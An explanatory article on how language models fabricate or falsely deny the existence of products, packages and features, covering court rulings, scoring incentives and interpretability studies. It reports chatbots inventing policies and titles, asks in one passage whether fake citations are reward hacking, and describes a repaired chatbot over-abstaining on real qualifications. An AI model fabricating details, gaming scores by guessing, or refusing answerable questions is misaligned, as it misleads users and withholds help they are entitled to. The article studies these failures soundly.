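# Training language models to answer whether a specific product or service exists

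## What is a model being asked when someone asks whether a product exists?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, about software packages, phone plans, clinics and companies, some of which do not exist. A model can describe a nonexistent product as fluently as a real one, with a price and a launch date, and it can also say that a product on sale does not exist. Developers have tried to reduce both errors by training models to decline when they lack the answer, by checking names against official lists or documents, and by changing how a model words a doubtful answer. The best evidence concerns software packages, because official lists of package names make answers easy to check. There is less evidence on ordinary products and companies.

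Soundslice, a website for practising music, has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Soundslice's co-founder Adrian Holovaty (2025) described finding odd uploads in the error logs. They were screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, guitar notation typed in ordinary keyboard characters, which Soundslice had never supported. Holovaty was puzzled for some weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found that its answers included instructions to create a Soundslice account and import tablature there. New users kept arriving with that expectation. The company considered posting disclaimers but built the importer instead. Holovaty knew of no earlier case of a company adding a feature for this reason, and he had mixed feelings about it.

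The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, concerns a refund rule. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's own page on bereavement fares, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied in time, and did not get the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The case shows what a made-up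 policy can cost a company, but it is not evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada never disclosed how the chatbot worked.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify responsible for its AI chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued the company, whose managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's site whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "specialists in aesthetic medicine", and in response to a third question it called them "specialists in aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do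 not exist in German medicine. The court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS.

### Existence claims and feature claims

Soundslice is a real service, Air Canada sells bereavement fares, and the two doctors practise, but the software got a function, a refund rule and a qualification wrong. These are feature claims, meaning statements that something real has a given function, parameter, price or policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a trade-press report on such disputes, describes another. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, told a developer about a new policy limiting each subscription to one device. A co-founder had to explain on Reddit that no such policy existed,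 but the story had already spread on programmers' forums.

An existence claim states that a named product, service, package, API (the set of commands through which one program uses another) or organization does or does not exist. Euronews (2026) reported a false existence claim in an AI-generated article on an Australian travel operator's website. The article recommended Weldborough Hot Springs in Tasmania, which have never existed, and tourists went to find them.

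The line between the two kinds can be fine. In June 2025 a man in China used an AI app to look up a university. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the app invented a campus, kept to the claim when he challenged it, and then offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it proved wrong. He sued the developer. Ivy Liang, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the same error as an incorrect campus address. On the first account this is a false existence claim, on the second a false feature claim about a campus that may well be there, and someone scoring the answer would have to decide which. (The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the suit, partly because the man had shown no actual harm. In DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the firm's lawyers take the Canadian and German rulings as signs that courts will hold companies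 to what their chatbots produce. Those defendants had misdescribed their own services on their own websites, whereas the Hangzhou defendant had developed a general-purpose app, which may explain much of the difference.)

The distinction matters because the two kinds of claim need different evidence, and a model that gets every package name right may still invent many of their functions. Someone can check whether a package exists by looking up its name in a list, but has to consult the documentation or the code to check whether it reads a certain file format.

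### Direct questions and presupposing questions

"Is there a product called X?" is a direct question that can be answered with yes or no. "What does X cost?" is a presupposing question because it assumes that X exists. If X doesn't exist, every price is wrong, and a correct reply has to reject that assumption. This is harder than answering "no", and the difference may affect how often models answer incorrectly.

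The Aesthetify exchange contained both forms. Asking whether the doctors were specialists is direct, while asking which specialist title they hold presupposes that they hold one. The Hamm court found nothing slanted or suggestive in the questions, so it left open whether a company would also be responsible for errors provoked by a slanted question. A linguist would call the second question suggestive, but customers do ask such questions, and a customer chatbot has to handle them. The wording also doesn't fully explain the errors, since the direct questions drew false answers too.

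A model's answer often implies that a product exists when nobody has asked whether it does. ChatGPT's answers included the tablature importer as a step in a set of instructions. Similarly, code that loads a package implies that the package exists.

### The possible outcomes

What counts as a good answer depends on whether the name is real.

| The answer | The name is real | The name is invented |
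|---|---|---|
| Treats the thing as real and describes it | Correct answer if the details are true; fabrication if they are invented | Fabrication |
| Denies that the thing exists | False denial | Correct answer |
| Professes not to know the name and gives no details | Abstention | Abstention |

A fabrication describes a nonexistent product, service or feature as if it were real. People commonly call this a "hallucination", but they also use that word for many other kinds of false output. A false denial treats a real product, service or feature as nonexistent. This can also cause harm, such as when a customer gives up on a service that would have helped or a small firm unknowingly loses a sale.

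An abstention is a reply that withholds the requested fact, and in practice it can be hard to distinguish from a denial. If the question is "What does X cost?" and the model replies that X does not appear to exist, a scorer who looks only for prices will count the reply as an abstention. This does no harm if X is invented, because the reply is also correct, but if X is real, the scorer has recorded a false denial as if it were caution.

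A model over-abstains when it declines to answer about a real thing that it could have described correctly. Aesthetify's repair probably made its chatbot do this. After the association's warning letter, the company instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppressed the word in its output. The false answers stopped, but Aesthetify had also employed doctors who really did hold specialist titles, and had advertised this on its website. The repaired chatbot could apparently no longer confirm those titles.

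A model that abstained on every name would never fabricate, but it would be useless. A better measure is therefore selectivity, which is how much more often a model abstains on invented names than on real ones.

### "X does not exist" and "I do not know of X"

"X does not exist" is a claim about the world, and it is false if X exists anywhere. "I do not know of X" is a claim about the speaker, and it can be true even when X exists. Most speakers, for example, do not know of most small businesses. The two replies sound alike, and a user may do the same thing after reading either.

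People pass from the second claim to the first all the time, often with good reason. Someone who has never heard of a European country called Valdonia can safely conclude that there isn't one, because they would have heard. The inference is only as good as that last clause, and a little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let *p* be the share of names in users' questions that are real, and *m* the share of those real names that the model fails to recognize. Assume, generously, that it never mistakes an invented name for a familiar one. Then, among the names it does not recognize, the share that are truly invented is

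(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *m*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of the names people ask about are real. If the model fails to recognize only 2% of the real ones, about 85% of the names it doesn't recognize are invented, and "X does not exist" is a reasonable guess. If it fails to recognize half of the real ones, as it might with local firms, that share drops to about 18%. A model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would then be wrong about four times in five, whereas "I do not know of X" would be true every time.

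So not recognizing a name can justify a flat denial in one domain but only an admission of ignorance in another. The difference is coverage, meaning how much of what exists in the domain the speaker could be expected to have encountered or could look up. Whether models have an internal state anything like not recognizing a name is a separate, empirical question.

### Domains with a complete list, and domains without one

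The question is easy to answer for published software packages because a registry officially lists every name published in a system. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the registry for the programming language Python, and npm is the one for JavaScript. PyPI's documentation page *Index API* describes a single web request that returns all registered projects. A name missing from the result is definitely not a package on PyPI, though a package with that name may exist in another language's registry or on a company's private server.

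PyPI's list of packages is complete only at the moment of the lookup. In March 2026 it held 736,344 packages with at least one published version, up from 311,063 in 2021, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026). PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, over a sixth of that March total. Checking against a year-old copy, even one that was complete at the time, would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that many existing packages don't exist.

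Anyone with a library's code can also list its functions. A question about whether a function exists should specify the library's version, because a function can be added in one release and removed in a later one. The packages in the piwheels count had 8,234,245 versions in total, about eleven each.

A package's presence on the list shows only that somebody uploaded something under that name. One package on PyPI exists only to tell people that a certain program does not support their version of Python. An attacker can also register a name that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting. A model that then recommends the package is right that it exists but is giving dangerous advice.

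Even Britain, which keeps good business statistics, has no single database of every active business, according to the methodology note to the Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2024*. The department's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025) puts the private sector at 5.7 million businesses. Of these, 3.0 million, or 54%, were not registered for either VAT, the sales tax, or PAYE, the system through which employers pay staff taxes. Statisticians estimate the size of this group from a labour survey, and their total for the whole sector has a margin of 123,000 in either direction. A model's failure to find any trace of a self-employed plumber in Leeds is therefore almost no evidence about whether the plumber exists.

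Most kinds of consumer products and private services have no official list, though a few, such as licensed medicines, do. A shop can start selling something under a new name without reporting it to anyone, and a tool that a firm built for its own staff may leave no public trace.

Whether a domain is listed also depends on who is answering. Air Canada's refund rules are a listed domain for the airline, which writes them and can check any answer against them, whereas a general chatbot may or may not have learned them. Medical specialist titles in Germany are also listed, in the training regulations of the regional medical chambers, though the wording varies somewhat between chambers. Aesthetify's chatbot invented two titles that anyone with those regulations could have ruled out.

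### Where a model's answer comes from

A model that answers without looking anything up relies on what it learned in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The developer doesn't enter facts one by one. The model can later recall facts about a product because learning them helped it predict the text. What it can recall this way is called its parametric memory, which contains no list of products to check and no entries recording that a product doesn't exist.

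A model's training data also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it contains little or nothing. From memory alone, the model can't distinguish a product launched after that date from one that never existed. Its knowledge of product features can also go out of date. The claim that Soundslice accepts ASCII tablature was a fabrication until Soundslice built an importer for it. A model that had accurately learned the earlier facts would now wrongly deny that the feature exists.

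A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with the kind of answer they want, which can include answers saying that the model does not know. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks the result. The grader's scoring rule determines whether "I do not know of X" scores higher or lower than a guess.

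Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system searches the web, a registry or a collection of documents, and gives the model the results along with the user's question. This is called retrieval grounding when the answer is supposed to be based on those results. It can provide information from after the knowledge cutoff, and it can let the model check a list instead of relying on memory. But the model can still write something that the documents don't support. Aesthetify maintained that its chatbot drew only on the company's own web texts and FAQs, and both sides agreed that those contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. They also contained no statement that the two men were not specialists. The website did mention colleagues who held a real surgical title, which may have led to the first wrong answer, though nobody established this in court.

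## Why does training produce confident answers about products that do not exist?

The best-known explanation comes from four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that developers then score models in a way that rewards guessing. *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

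In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described a nonexistent investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange. None of them searched the web or answered "I don't know".

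### Why pretraining leaves errors

Pretraining teaches a model to match the probabilities of the text in its training data. That text is full of names, prices and dates, so a model that matches it has to produce names, prices and dates too. It would be easy to build a system that never states a falsehood, by storing a fixed set of questions with their answers and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining doesn't produce such a system because it wouldn't match the training text.

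Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing with a sorting task. Imagine a deck of cards with a statement on each. Half the deck consists of true statements from the training text, and the other half of false but plausible ones picked at random. The task is to label each card valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it assigns every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible false statements and |V| valid ones, the sorter accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is then

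error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and their total probability in its training text.

The proof covers the two mistakes the sorter can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement's card makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the deck, so the model writes the statement more than twice as often as it appears in the deck. Now suppose the sorter rejects some true statements, which together make up 30% of the training text and so 15% of the deck. If δ is small, about 30% of what the model writes must also come from below the cut-off. But few true statements fall below the cut-off, and each has a probability of at most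 1/|E|, so nearly all of that 30% must be false.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by a single factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple corrections. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, their 70% predictions come true 70% of the time.

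Suppose a gadget went on sale last year, but the model's training data didn't include the date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half the examples, the sorter is wrong half the time, and the theorem implies that the model will write a wrong date at least 99.7% of the time. The model's actual error rate is 364/365. Spelling, by contrast, follows rules that a good model can learn, so models rarely misspell words.

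This argument holds even if the training data contains no mistakes, but it requires the model to be calibrated, and later training can destroy calibration. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect hallucination only in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, and reject the common view that it is inevitable in every language model.

### Facts that appear only once

A method that Alan Turing devised can estimate how much is missing from a training set, even though nobody can list what is missing. Suppose someone writes down the brand of every passing bicycle, and a fifth of the entries are brands that appear only once. The chance that the next bicycle is a brand not yet on the list is then also about a fifth.

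Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that have no pattern, where knowing one is no help with the next. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a pretrained model's error rate on such questions is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

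where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. The term with *N* is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in a very large training set, the base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times over, and models rarely get them wrong.

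The number of singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, indicates how many similar facts never appeared there at all. The errors fall on those missing facts, so a model might recall every singleton perfectly and still make them.

None of this work measures how often product facts appear in training data, so applying the result to them is an inference, though it seems fairly safe. Thousands of pages give the price of a famous phone, while the cancellation fee of a local gym may be on one page or none. The theorem also assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A small company's customers ask about its obscure products more often than that, which makes wrong answers more likely.

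Unlike prices, names follow patterns. A model can learn from existing packages what a Python tool for reading spreadsheets would probably be called, but not whether anyone has published one under that name. Ten thousand common words make 100 million two-word names, almost all of which look plausible. That is more than 130 names for every package PyPI held in March 2026, so almost none of them belong to a real package.

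The singleton rate probably doesn't fully explain invented names, however. Few book and article titles should be singletons, because authors and publishers publicize them, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues, who point out this difficulty, suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. The same could be true of product names, which companies also publicize.

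Guo and Li give a more exact reason in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026). They assume that the model has seen every real item and may treat everything else as false, so its only limitation is memory. They prove that the model uses that memory most efficiently by giving the same high confidence to every real item and to some fraction *q* of the invented ones. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits per real item. With ten bits per real package name, for instance, *q* is about one in a thousand, so 100 million plausible names would include nearly 100,000 invented ones that the model could not tell from real ones.

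Their experiments are closer to questions about products than questions about birthdays are. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, to tell real items from invented ones, using 10,000 real ISBNs (the 13-digit numbers that identify books) in some runs and 10,000 random numbers in others. The invented ISBNs imitated the publisher prefixes of real ones. Across twelve runs, the model stored 14–22% more information per item than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Real ISBNs were no easier for the model than random digits, even though its pretraining data included ISBNs.

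On this account, requiring the model to be more confident before it answers reduces fabrications but makes it refuse more questions about real products and services. Giving it an outside list to check removes the limit set by its memory.

### What fine-tuning adds

Developers could use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline, but two 2024 experiments on models now long out of date showed that it can also teach a model to answer instead.

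Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, it made more errors about things it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. A company that fine-tunes a model on its catalogue is doing something similar, though the experiment didn't involve catalogues.

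According to Guo and Li's theory, however, extra training on arbitrary facts should help, because the model then uses more of its memory for them. They also advise emphasizing the rejection of false items during training. Their own training data included invented items labelled as false, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used only true answers. This may explain the different conclusions, but nobody has compared the two approaches on product names.

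Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a fine-tuned model was asked an unfamiliar question, its answer tended to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. Models trained on confident answers to those examples gave confident answers, and when the researchers replaced those answers with "I don't know", the models tended to say that. The experiments used trivia and multiple-choice questions, but the same thing could easily happen with products. A model whose fine-tuning data confidently describes obscure software would learn to describe any software it doesn't recognize, including software that doesn't exist. Training it to say "I don't know" would also make that its default answer about real but obscure software.

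### Why scoring rewards a guess

After fine-tuning, developers choose between versions of a model largely by test scores. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

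Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has graders rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

They also compared two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the prompt told both models to always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

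An old remedy is to penalize errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error cost *L* points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold *t*, the tester sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of a price then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from stating it, so it should abstain.

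| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

"It does not exist" also counts as an answer under this rule, and it can be wrong. In the first section's hypothetical example, an unfamiliar name had about an 85% chance of being invented if the model knew nearly all the real ones. With a penalty of 3, a flat denial then earns 0.4 points on average. If the model knew only half of the real names, the chance was about 18%, and a denial loses 2.3 points on average, so the model should say it doesn't know the name.

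This works only if the grader counts a false denial as an error. If the grader counts it as an abstention, the model receives no penalty, and training won't discourage false denials. The share of real names also matters. If 90% of the names in a yes-or-no test are real and the test measures only accuracy, a model can score 90% by always answering yes.

Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to the old remedy. Testers should state the penalty in the question itself (an "open rubric"), and they should do this in the main tests that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. In a trial on SimpleQA, four leading models of the time answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors but also lowered plain accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, the same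 check raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer would therefore drop the check if judging by plain accuracy but keep it if judging by the penalized score.

### Objections to the theory and the remedy

The mathematics describes an idealized setting in which facts follow no pattern, each question has one correct answer and the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the predicted link between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and treats every error as equally bad. *Innovation* (2026) looks for the weakest condition that would still imply hallucination in an earlier version of the theory. It notes that both of that version's main quantities can only be estimated indirectly. A prediction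 about phone plans, for example, would therefore be hard to check.

The claim about incentives has less direct support than the claim about pretraining. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a version of it on citations, using 900 questions and twelve checkpoints (saved stages of training) from open models. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. But if rewards were the cause, Naboulsi expected the rise to be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. Plain instruction-following could also explain the results, because a model trained to do what users ask will supply citations on request. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. Asking a model to recommend a package is a similar request, so the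 same doubt applies there.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstaining helps but argues that a model that abstains still fails the task, because its picture of the world is incomplete. It favours remedies that supply the missing information, such as web search. Kalai and colleagues had already argued that search doesn't fully solve the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Both points seem right for products. A customer who wants a price needs someone to look it up, but a search won't find a price if the product doesn't exist.

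A more serious problem is that a model may be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong. The penalty rule rewards abstaining when the chance of being right is below the threshold, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule does not ensure that the model can estimate that chance accurately. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have this problem. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

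*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many correct answers a model would have to withhold to make fewer errors. The estimate depends on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, and published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, it meant withholding about 28%. If product questions behave the same way, a shop's chatbot that rarely invented anything would also refuse many questions it could have answered. Part of the problem may be that models fail to act on signals they already have. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues,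 2026) found that they often answer despite internal signs that a question is unanswerable.

Some models also appear to respond to the option of abstaining but not to the stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open rubrics on twelve checkpoints of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did generally abstain more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

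This is evidence against relying on existing models to obey a stated penalty. It is weaker evidence against the main proposal, which is to change the scores that developers compete on, because nobody had selected these models using such scores. It also doesn't show whether training with such penalties works.

Developers may not want to change the scores. Wei Xing, an academic writing in The Conversation, argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that having a model work out how certain it is takes far more computing than letting it guess. On this view, the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations, however the tests are scored. The incentives may differ for a company whose chatbot answers questions about its own products, since Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot gave a confident but wrong answer about refunds.

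## Does a model register internally that a name is unfamiliar?

Several small and mid-sized models carry an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but they often make up an answer anyway. Researchers look for the signal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as real and invented names, so that the total is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe also works on new names, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need labels, is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns, called features, out of a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers work out what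 a feature stands for from the text that activates it. They can also add more of it while the model is running, which is called steering, and see whether the answers change.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature in the dictionaries, they compared how often known and unknown names activated it. They picked the features that best separated known from unknown names in their worst category, which excluded features that worked only for film titles.

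One of the resulting features is active on the real title "12 Angry Men", and its counterpart is active on the made-up title "20 Angry Men". The same two features distinguish the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from a made-up "Turquoise Submarine". A model would need to make a similar distinction when a customer gets a product's name slightly wrong.

Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding the unknown-name feature made it abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe, but reduced abstentions only slightly across the whole set. The larger Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The dictionaries came from the base model, so the distinction existed before chat training,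 which apparently reused it.

When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards yes even for unknown names, and steering with the signal changed this only a little.

### A default refusal that a familiar name switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now two years old. The features that make Claude say it lacks the information are on by default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress them, and Claude answers. A question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, leaves them on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

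The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

Suppose someone asks what the Lego Brickharp costs, and Lego has never made such a thing. "Lego" should activate known-entity features and weaken the default refusal, while "Brickharp" should activate unfamiliar-name features and strengthen it. If the effect of "Lego" is stronger, the model answers with a typical price for a Lego set, based on its training. Nothing in this process checks whether Lego sells a Brickharp. The model would probably still refuse if the question were about an unknown company's Brickharp, so a famous brand may make fabrication more likely.

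This is an extrapolation, because Anthropic's examples were people. Invented products are often harder to spot than the Brickharp, since companies build names from ordinary words and numbers. In "Lego Garden Studio 2", only the combination is unfamiliar. ChatGPT also described an importer that Soundslice, a real service, didn't have. That error fits the pattern, though nobody has published a trace of what happened inside the model.

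### Why detecting the signal doesn't give control over the answer

The clearest mismatch between signal and behaviour comes from Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. (The separation was partly easy. The size of the numbers that represent the name before the first layer was enough to sort 83% of the names.)

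Every feature or probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The directions that distinguished invented names were nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals, at 83° by one method and about 93° by another. Pushing the activations along the 93° direction made the model fabricate more. Pushing them instead along a direction tilted 15° from detection towards refusal raised abstention on a harder set of questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly abstained on one of 55 real questions. However, the same intervention had little effect on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

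The problem also occurs in models other than Gemma. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, mixed with invented names. The table gives results for the largest model in each of the four families. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks real names above invented ones.

| Model | Probe's AUROC | Abstained on invented names | Abstained on real names |
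|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0 of 400 answers | 0 of 1,200 answers |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 1,200 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 246 of 400 | 533 of 1,200 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 1,200 |

Three of the models never abstained, although a probe could predict from their activations which names were invented. Gemma-4-12B abstained on 62% of the answers about invented names and 44% of those about real ones, a selectivity of only 17 percentage points. It also abstained more than half the time on questions about real people but only 3% of the time on questions about cities. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.786, so the probes may partly be detecting odd spelling.

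*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026), a workshop paper, repeated the search for features on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found a similar result. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. A plain probe reached 0.887, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Steering that feature did not improve the model's choices about when to abstain. Removing 200 features together raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero. This intervention had a large effect, which looked like success until the answers were checked.

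Ferrando and colleagues got such strong results from steering partly because they pushed their features far beyond the values that ordinary text produces. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) retested the same features in Gemma 2 2B. Steering at the original strength raised abstention from 33% to 79%. Setting the unknown-name feature to a high value within its natural range changed abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Copying the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones transferred only about 12% of the usual difference in abstention. Anthropic's researchers also had to push their features much harder than normal, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

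So the steering experiments show that someone can force a model to abstain this way, but not that the model normally decides this way. Information about whether a name is known may be spread over many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li computed one broad direction from the average difference between known and unknown names. Copying the values along this direction from unknown names into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Copying them the other way removed only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

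Broad directions can also strongly control abstention. In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka raised abstention about well-known athletes from 24% to 100% by steering towards "unfamiliar". Steering the opposite way cut abstention about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. However, the experiment covered only one model and one kind of name, and it tested the direction on the same athletes used to define it.

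Counting abstentions by how replies begin can also overstate them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), steering the activations of Qwen3-1.7B made its replies begin like refusals, but only about a third of them were refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations worked equally well.

### When the push to abstain comes too late

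Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or lacked a document needed for one step of the reasoning.

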